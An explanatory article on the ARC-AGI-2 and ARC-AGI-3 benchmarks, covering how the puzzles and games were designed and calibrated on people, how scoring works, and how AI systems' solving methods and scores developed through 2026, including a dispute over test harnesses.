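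ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, keeps the grids and the ten colours but requires more steps of reasoning. In many of the older puzzles, one rule such as "objects fall down" was enough. The new ones combine several rules. In one, the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same form. In another, the test-taker places objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on where the last one went. In a third, the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes in the left or right stack.

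Some of the puzzles define their own symbols. In one, part of the grid works like the key on a map. The colour of each small rectangle in the key is the colour to use for larger shapes with the same number of holes. A solver has to recognise that the rectangles are a key and not another pattern to complete.

The designers removed the puzzles that entrants had solved in 2020. They also compared the remaining puzzles, looking for any two that a single program would probably solve. The benchmark now has three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 puzzles each, and 1,000 public training puzzles of mixed difficulty.

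### Calibrating ARC-AGI-2 on people

This time the designers did the human testing themselves, in San Diego, with 407 people from a variety of occupations. They paid each participant $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62 per cent of them, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. Their occupation, mathematical background and programming experience had no clear relationship with how well they did. This is good evidence that the puzzles don't reward specialist knowledge, at least among adults in one American city.

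A puzzle could go into an evaluation set only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts (nearly a third of the puzzles have more than one). The designers then divided the puzzles among the three sets so that average human accuracy differed between sets by no more than one percentage point.

ARC Prize reports the result as a human score of 100 per cent, which means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. It doesn't require any one person to have solved them all. On the selected puzzles, Chollet and colleagues report success in 66 per cent of attempts, or 75 per cent when they group the results by puzzle. The launch announcement gives an average of 60 per cent. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the figure at 53 per cent or less for the semi-private set, on which most AI systems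 are scored. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle in that set solved it.

The post also notes that some very hard puzzles will have got through by luck. Suppose that only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle, and that nine people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of such puzzles would pass the filter. Others may have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize says it allows two attempts partly because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous.

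However, the averages probably understate what people can do. The designers counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, and the pay encouraged participants to skip hard puzzles and look for easy ones. With more time and a reason to persist, the same people might well have solved more. The results suggest that an average adult solves somewhat more than half of the evaluation puzzles in a couple of minutes each, and that members of a small group, working separately, can together solve all of them. A system that scores 70 per cent therefore does better than the average adult but worse than the group.

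### Core knowledge is a human choice

Core knowledge is a list of what human infants know, not a neutral minimum that any intelligent system must have. A system that developed in another way might have different basic notions and learn very efficiently from them, yet fail these puzzles. Even a system that has all the items on the list may not have them in a convenient form. For example, a language model that receives a grid as rows of digits has to work out which digits are above one another before it can identify a square that a person would see immediately.

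The designers also look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and ARC Prize has defined AGI as the point at which nobody can find any more of them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's complaint about CAPTCHAs applies here to some extent, because a task that separates people from current machines does not necessarily measure intelligence. ARC-AGI has a better claim to measure it than distorted letters do, because its puzzles are based on an argument about learning as well as on what machines find difficult.

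ARC Prize defends the human mind as the natural reference point because it is the only known example of general intelligence. Chollet's definition allows for this because it measures intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and he chose a human range. Researchers who find this too narrow have proposed tests over all computable tasks, which have their own difficulties. The public training puzzles are also meant to teach core knowledge to systems that lack it.

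That reply works if the claim is that ARC-AGI compares machines with people on tasks that suit people. It doesn't show that a system which fails is unintelligent. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the system used the intended concepts, since it might have found some other regularity in the digits. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) focuses on this difference between answering correctly and using the intended concepts. It studies puzzles based on the same core knowledge and criticises the usual practice of reporting accuracy alone.

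### The score leaves out efficiency

The other objection is more damaging because it uses Chollet's own definition. He defines intelligence as efficiency, but the score is a percentage of correct answers. Suppose one system solves 80 per cent of the puzzles after seeing only the public training set, and another does so after practising on ten million similar puzzles. They get the same score, although his formula would rate the first far higher.

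The design was supposed to prevent this by giving everyone the same priors and experience. It controls the examples shown in each puzzle, but not what a system learned beforehand, and a secret test set helps only if its puzzles are unlike those developers can produce for practice. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges this problem in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can repeatedly have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on so many similar puzzles, intentionally or not, that they had much less need to adapt to new ones. This affects how to interpret the best scores on ARC-AGI-1, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts at over 96 per cent.

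Since ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has published the cost per puzzle next to each score. This exposes systems that succeed only through an enormous search, but it doesn't measure the quantity in Chollet's formula, because it covers the computing used to answer a puzzle and not the earlier training. The cost also falls when chips get cheaper, even if the system learns no better. The human figure of $17 per puzzle is also a problem, because most of it comes from attendance fees. ARC Prize thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5.

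Time would be no easier to use, because published estimates differ. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. LeGris and colleagues measured more than four minutes per attempt on even the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including the time spent drawing the answer, while Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

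The prize competition limits computing instead. In 2025, each entry had 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 puzzles. That is three minutes per puzzle, close to the time people took in San Diego. The limit did not cover training, which entrants could do beforehand for as long as they liked. ARC-AGI-3 was the first version to include efficiency in the score, by counting the moves a system makes in an unfamiliar game.

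## How AI systems came to solve the grid puzzles, and what that showed

In December 2026, an entry to the annual ARC Prize competition solved 91.25 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The previous year's winner had solved 24.03 per cent with the same hardware and twelve-hour limit. The puzzles were secret in both years, so memorised answers cannot explain the rise. Whether it shows that AI systems can now solve unfamiliar problems depends on how they solved the puzzles and how much they had trained on similar ones.

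### Searching for a program

The first public competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries used brute-force program search, which the designers of ARC-AGI-2 later tried to block. The software searched for a combination of simple operations that produced all the example outputs, then ran it on the test input.

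The number of possible programs grows very fast with their length. With 50 operations, there are 50³, or 125,000, three-step programs, which a computer can easily check, but 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, six-step programs. The winning entry in 2020 solved only about a fifth of the private puzzles, and scores rose slowly over the next few years. ARC Prize announced a record of 39 per cent in June 2024 and the first score above 40 per cent that July.

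Language models made the search more selective. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). A model trained on a lot of code tends to propose sensible programs early, so the search can reach a long program without checking billions of others.

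A program can fit every example and still be wrong. Suppose the rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape happens to be red in all three examples. "Keep the red shape" fits equally well, and gives the wrong answer if the largest shape in the test is blue.

### Training on the puzzle itself

In 2024, a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles using another method, test-time training. The team took a language model that wrote grids as text and trained it further on each new puzzle before it answered, whereas developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) before they release it.

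Three examples are very little to train on, so the software makes more. In a version that Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested, it hides the output of each example in turn and uses the other two as clues, which turns one puzzle into three practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting each practice puzzle gives eight versions, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. The puzzles stay valid as long as the software changes every grid in a puzzle in the same way, because the grids still follow one consistent rule, even if "objects fall down" has become "objects fall left".

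After this training, the ARChitects' model produced several candidate answers. The software rotated each candidate together with its puzzle and favored those to which the model assigned a high probability in every orientation. A wrong answer that looks plausible in one orientation is less likely to look plausible in all of them.

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of Nvidia built on this design in 2025. Their entry, NVARC, won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with a score of 24.03 per cent, at 20 cents per puzzle. Its model had only about 4 billion parameters but beat many far larger and more expensive ones, and Nvidia presented the result as a victory over such models. By the time ARC Prize published the results, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 per puzzle.

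### OpenAI's o3 and the models after it

Commercial developers had made their own breakthrough on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7 per cent of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5 per cent. o3 was a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4o, which answered almost immediately, had solved about 5 per cent.

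ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later. ARC Prize estimated from partial testing that the cheaper version of o3 would score 4 per cent on it, at $200 per puzzle. Some drop was likely because the new puzzles needed more steps, but people solved roughly 60 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in both versions, though under different conditions. Much of o3's success on the older puzzles therefore seems to have depended on features that mattered little to people.

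Scores on the new set then rose quickly. These are results on the semi-private puzzles:

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by mid-2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | by mid-2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

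Longer reasoning accounts for part of the rise, although some of that reasoning is wasted. ARC Prize (2025) describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### Refinement loops

Poetiq, a startup, got its 54 per cent from a refinement loop, software that repeatedly checks a model's answer and asks for a better one. A typical loop works like this:

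1. The model writes a program that might turn the example inputs into the example outputs.
2. The software runs the program on the examples.
3. If any output is wrong, the software sends the errors back to the model.
4. The model revises the program, and the loop repeats until the program fits every example or the budget runs out.

Other versions keep a population of candidates and develop the most promising. Jeremy Berman's system did this with rules in plain English. Eric Pang's used Python programs and also built a library of useful pieces of code from them.

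Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 percentage points but made it about 38 times as expensive. The price soon fell. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by Christmas Poetiq had reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) lists higher scores by mid-2026, including 95.1 per cent at $8.71 for a system from the company Imbue and 87.8 per cent at $3.98 for its own system, Hourglass. These figures are less reliable than ARC Prize's because outside teams usually have to test on the public puzzles, whose answers are online.

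The loop can check a program against the examples but not against the test input, whose answer is hidden. Hourglass therefore solves each puzzle several times from scratch and submits the first answer that enough runs agree on. Agreement is evidence that the answer is right, though all the runs can make the same mistake if the examples suggest the wrong rule.

ARC-AGI suits this method unusually well because every puzzle includes worked examples, and running a program on them immediately shows whether it fails. ARC Prize thinks that reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when the underlying model knows enough about the subject and the task provides this kind of feedback. Making a planning decision or writing a letter of condolence provides no comparable feedback, so a high score on the puzzles is weak evidence of how well a system would do either.

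### Coding agents and the results of December 2026

A programmer sets the order of the steps in a refinement loop, whereas a coding agent is a language model that chooses its own next step, such as running a test, counting the shapes in a grid or rewriting a file. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which several coding agents work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, each writing and testing programs. Another component, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

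Frieder's entry scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. It ran offline on four graphics processors with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model on the same hardware, with a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.67 per cent. The 30-point gap must come from differences in how the two teams compressed, trained and ran the model. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

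The official results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set 85 per cent as the target and guaranteed the grand prize to the top score because 2026 was the last year of official Kaggle competitions on these puzzles.

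Chen scored 109.5 out of 120 on the private puzzles, where a puzzle with more than one test input can earn partial credit. That is 7.5 points above the target of 102, more than a couple of lucky guesses would explain. It is also well above the average adult's score.

The hardware and time limit did not change between 2025 and 2026, so the whole improvement must have come from better software and better models. Entrants did not have to produce all of it themselves, because they could start from open models that companies had trained at far greater expense.

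### Very small models and a solver without a neural network

Other researchers have tried to solve the puzzles with as little prior training as possible. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than NVARC's model. It keeps a draft answer and numerical working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, the network updates the notes several times and then uses them to correct the draft. The model solved 45 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 8 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 ones.

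Isaac Liao's CompressARC has 76,000 parameters, which start as random numbers, and it trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. The training favours the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. For example, in the first public training puzzle, listing the 81 cells of an output takes about 269 bits, because each cell has ten possible colours. Describing where to copy the nine-cell input takes far fewer. A system that finds this shorter description has found something close to the puzzle's rule. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle took about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

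Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on the examples from both the public training and the public evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The whole run took an hour and a half. The network scored only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Small models have since improved. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the 2026 public leaderboard, more than NVARC scored in 2025 with a model about fifty times as large.

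AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network. It evolves short programs that compress the examples, using hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns to guide the search. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33 per cent) at $0.000035 each, making it more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the detectors, as it did with the search programs of 2020.

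Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together, but the evidence is weak because one lucky run could account for most of the gain. Nguyen and Trinh found that NVARC's released model averages 28.96 per cent on the semi-private puzzles by itself, and that scores from repeated runs of the same system have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

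### How much practice the large models had

NVARC's model had learned from 3.26 million practice samples, many of them variations on synthetic puzzles (puzzles that a computer had generated).

ARC Prize found signs that a commercial model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had also been exposed to the puzzles. ARC Prize's testing software sends the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC and nothing to show which colour each number stands for. Yet the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

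ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in Gemini. The colours show that the model knew the format, which is not surprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. ARC Prize calls the effect of so much practice on similar puzzles knowledge-dependent overfitting, because a model may do well on the hidden puzzles without becoming equally good at unfamiliar problems elsewhere. The foundation could not tell how much this had raised the scores.

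Nguyen and Trinh measured the effect of extra practice more directly. They generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules and took unusual care to make each puzzle fit only one rule. They rejected a puzzle if it could be solved by any of twelve crude shortcuts, such as always cropping away the background or copying an example output. They also compared each puzzle's rule with up to eight similar rules, and rejected the puzzle unless every similar rule gave the wrong output on at least two of the six pairs.

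More training on 1,920 genuine ARC puzzles raised NVARC's average score on the semi-private set from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent. A version trained on the genuine puzzles and all the synthetic ones scored 28.61 per cent, so adding the synthetic puzzles did not help.

The result is evidence against the idea that any large set of grid puzzles will raise the score, but it doesn't rule out that practice on similar puzzles helped the commercial models. NVARC had already practised on millions of samples, so it may have had little left to learn from another hundred thousand puzzles. The new puzzles also looked different from real ones. The output grid was the same size as the input in only 10 per cent of their pairs, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation set, so practice on closer imitations might have worked better.

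### Right answers, intended rules and eyesight

If a model has learned shortcuts, they may appear in its explanations. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues tested this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". They asked reasoning models, including o3, for both the output grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designer intended.

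When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But the rules they gave relied on surface features much more often than people's did. For instance, a rule might refer to the numbers that stand for colours, where a person would talk about objects. Such a rule can solve one puzzle but fail on another about the same concept, so accuracy alone overstated what these models had understood. The method is limited, though, because a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer.

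With pictures, by contrast, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often described the intended rule and then failed to apply it to the grid. A model can therefore reason soundly and still score low on images. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) makes this argument from an experiment with three sets of visual puzzles. A model first described each image separately in words, and a model then reasoned from the descriptions alone. This improved performance, and a manual check of the models' reasoning traced about 80 per cent of their failures to errors in perceiving the image.

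In *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*, which ARC Prize commended in 2025, Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. They trained a small vision network from scratch. A combination of several such networks scored about 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without a language model.

These findings make early failures weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seemed at the time. They also make later successes harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have come from reading grids more accurately.

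### A practised skill or an ability to handle novelty

The sceptical reading is that developers learned to solve these puzzles as they learn to pass any other test, through what The Decoder's headline calls "relentless AI optimization". Two facts support this view: o3 scored 75.7 per cent on one version of the format but only about 4 per cent on another, and NVARC used millions of practice samples. ARC Prize itself observed in 2025 that current systems' reasoning was tied to what the underlying model knew, which it thought was not true of people.

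The other reading is that the systems gained a real ability to work out new rules. They can learn the format and the common concepts from practice, but each hidden puzzle combines those concepts in its own way, and a solver still has to find the combination from a few examples. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's tests of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 22.8 per cent with reasoning effort set low and 42.4 per cent with it set high. If the model were only recalling answers, extra reasoning should have helped much less. CompressARC scored 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without any practice. ARC Prize accepts part of this case, and credits reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence".

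The second reading correctly describes what the systems do with a hidden puzzle, though the first explains what made it possible. Someone who has solved thousands of crosswords still has to think about a new clue, but their success doesn't show that they would quickly learn an unfamiliar game. The 2026 scores are good evidence that AI systems can find new rules in a familiar format when they have examples to check their work against.

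Scores on the puzzles are poor evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, which depends on how much a system needed to learn first. Frieder's entry scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and Vakde's scored 7 per cent, but Frieder started from a large language model, while Vakde's network was trained only on the puzzles. Vakde's entry might score higher on Chollet's formula if anyone could calculate it for the two.

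## Testing how a system learns an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. Unlike the puzzles, the games have no worked examples, instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher the fewer moves this takes.

In March the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. By November one of them had scored 100 per cent, but the same model scored 70 per cent when the testers changed the software around it.

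### A game as the player meets it

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player makes a move, so quick reflexes don't help.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game, known only by the code cd82, that has a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. A new player might press keys to see what happens and find that one rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player then has to realise that the pattern is a target, and that the container's direction determines which side the paint covers. After that, the player can plan the turns and dips that reproduce the target and reach the next level.

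This short session requires all four abilities that ARC Prize wanted to test. The player explores by pressing keys to see what they do, and models the game by working out how rotation affects the painting. The older puzzles also tested modelling. The player sets a goal by deciding to aim for the corner pattern, and plans by choosing a sequence of moves and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

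Every game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels add rules. In ar25, for example, the player has to discover on the first level that objects move in mirror image, and on the second that the mirror line can move too.

### Keeping out luck and familiar games

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the developers could assume only that players had core knowledge, as in the grid puzzles. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green meaning "go".

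Every game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check for overlap within the set, the designers asked whether a program that could play two of the games could be no more than half as long as two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Software then played the games at random, for up to a million moves at a time, to find levels that a player could win by accident. The designers allowed at most one win in 10,000 random attempts, except on the introductory levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

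Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the prize competition. The secret games use a wider range of rules than the public ones and overlap little with them. They were designed this way because developers had been able to train on huge numbers of imitations of the grid puzzles. Imitations of the public games should be less useful, though an outside tester still cannot see what a company has trained its model on.

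### Scoring by the number of moves

A move is an action that affects the game, so reasoning and tool use between moves don't count. In terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures how much experience a system needs within the game, but not the knowledge it started with or the computation it uses to choose each move.

The technical report's original formula compares the agent's moves with a human reference on each level, then combines the levels:

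```
Level score:   S = min(1, h / a)²

Game score:    E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + ... + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

Here h is the human number of moves, a is the agent's number, and n is the number of levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose people finish a level in 20 moves and an agent takes 40. The ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, and its square is 0.25, so the agent gets 25 per cent for that level. An agent that takes 20 moves gets 100 per cent. In this version of the formula, one that takes 10 also gets 100 per cent, because the cap prevents an agent from gaining extra credit by finding a loophole. A revision in April raised the cap to 1.15, so a fast level can partly make up for a slow one.

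The designers squared the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. They had reason to, because the two leading entries in a 2025 pilot competition had both worked by trying as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. An agent that finishes only some levels can still outscore one that finishes them all. An agent that finishes all five levels in twice as many moves as people need scores 25 per cent. One that matches people on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent, although many people would say that the slower agent had understood the game better.

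To limit costs, the testers also stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. An agent that finishes just before the cutoff gets 4 per cent for the level, and one that needs a few more moves gets nothing.

### The people who set the standard

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any special skill. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game finished. Participants had one attempt at each game and no instructions, and a typical attempt took between seven and eight minutes.

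Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore has the same limited meaning as it had for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a score of about 48 per cent is plausible because anyone who gives up on a game scores nothing for its later levels, which carry more weight.

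The human reference in the formula became easier to match after the launch. The original scoring rules used the second-lowest move count among participants for each level. The April version of the technical report uses the upper median instead, which is the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described the reference as the median among players who completed the level.

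If the second-best person took 15 moves on a level and the median person took 20, an agent that took 40 moves would have scored 14 per cent under the old rule and 25 per cent under the new one. The change matters more on levels that many people finished, and makes no difference where only two did, because the upper median of two results is also the second best. Some of the rise in scores after March could therefore have come from the new reference, but not much, because the early models hardly finished any levels.

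### Why the early models failed

Two versions of the technical report give slightly different scores for the March launch. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 0.37 per cent, and in the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 per cent. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not exceed 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of these last two models to find out why. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Most often, the models failed because they noticed what a key did without seeing what it was for. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen both the container turn and the paint dip, but it never connected them with the pattern in the corner and scored zero.

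The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. ARC Prize had kept real-world symbols out of the games, but a slight visual resemblance still misled the models.

A third problem was that winning a level could reinforce a wrong idea about how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, because that level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

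The two models had nearly identical scores but reasoned differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but then kept considering others. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This part of the comparison is less certain because GPT-5.5 did not show its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to rerun it in a mode that asked for more explanation.

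### The two settings OpenAI changed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games in July 2026. The company was puzzled that the score was still so low, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers looked at recordings of the model playing and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from ARC Prize's harness, the software around the model during the test.

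ARC Prize had made the harness deliberately simple. It gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and told each one, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." However, reasoning models do most of their thinking privately before they reply, and the harness discarded that thinking after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI, it had to work out the game again on every move.

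The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record had room for only about 42 grids, and a long game can take hundreds of moves.

OpenAI ran the model again with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and compaction summarises older material instead of deleting it when the record grows too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

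This is good evidence that the harness had held the model back, and it changes how to interpret the earlier error analysis. A model that loses its previous reasoning after each move would be expected to reopen questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. But the harness does not explain everything. Later in July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2 per cent for that model, before ARC Prize had introduced any alternative to its own harness.

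The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3 per cent directly with this 30.2 per cent, but OpenAI's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. ARC Prize calls the public games materially easier in its technical report but harder in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores under the official harness, 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report. If the public games are easier, OpenAI's model might not have beaten Opus 5 on the semi-private ones.

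The Decoder also reported a dispute about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. In reply, Chollet conceded part of OpenAI's case. He would still exclude a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the testers clearly report the settings and costs.

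### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize had adopted this distinction by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and tested the model both ways. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, including retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

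The table shows how scores on the semi-private games changed over the year. The December scores for both harnesses come from Faisal's report of ARC Prize's annual results, except Fable 5.2's adapter score, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't name the harness, but its scores for the other leading models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
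|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points under the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the leading models, especially since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

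The amount of reasoning mattered much less when GPT-6 Astra could keep it. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning setting at "none" and between 98 and 99.9 per cent at every higher setting. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent at "none", 17.5 per cent at "low" and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. The unexpected drop from "none" to "low" may occur because at "none" the model has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves, while at "low" it loses most of its reasoning.

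The best Standard run cost about $26,000, or $475 per game, and the best adapter run cost about $19,000, or $340 per game. Both exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The human participants cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

Success at the older puzzles did not guarantee success at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to the results page. Systems can evidently become good at finding rules in worked examples without becoming good at discovering them by experiment, at least on these tests.

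Smaller systems can also do well with the right software. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent on the private games, though the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents used short runs of moves to test ideas about a game, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files they could consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so it could learn about them only from its current working text and these files.

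### How efficiently Astra plays

With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human reference on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. At that average, Astra would need about 10 moves on a level that takes people 20. ARC Prize compares this with the "median tested human", but the reference excludes people who failed to finish a level. Astra is therefore being compared with the median successful player, which makes its result more impressive.

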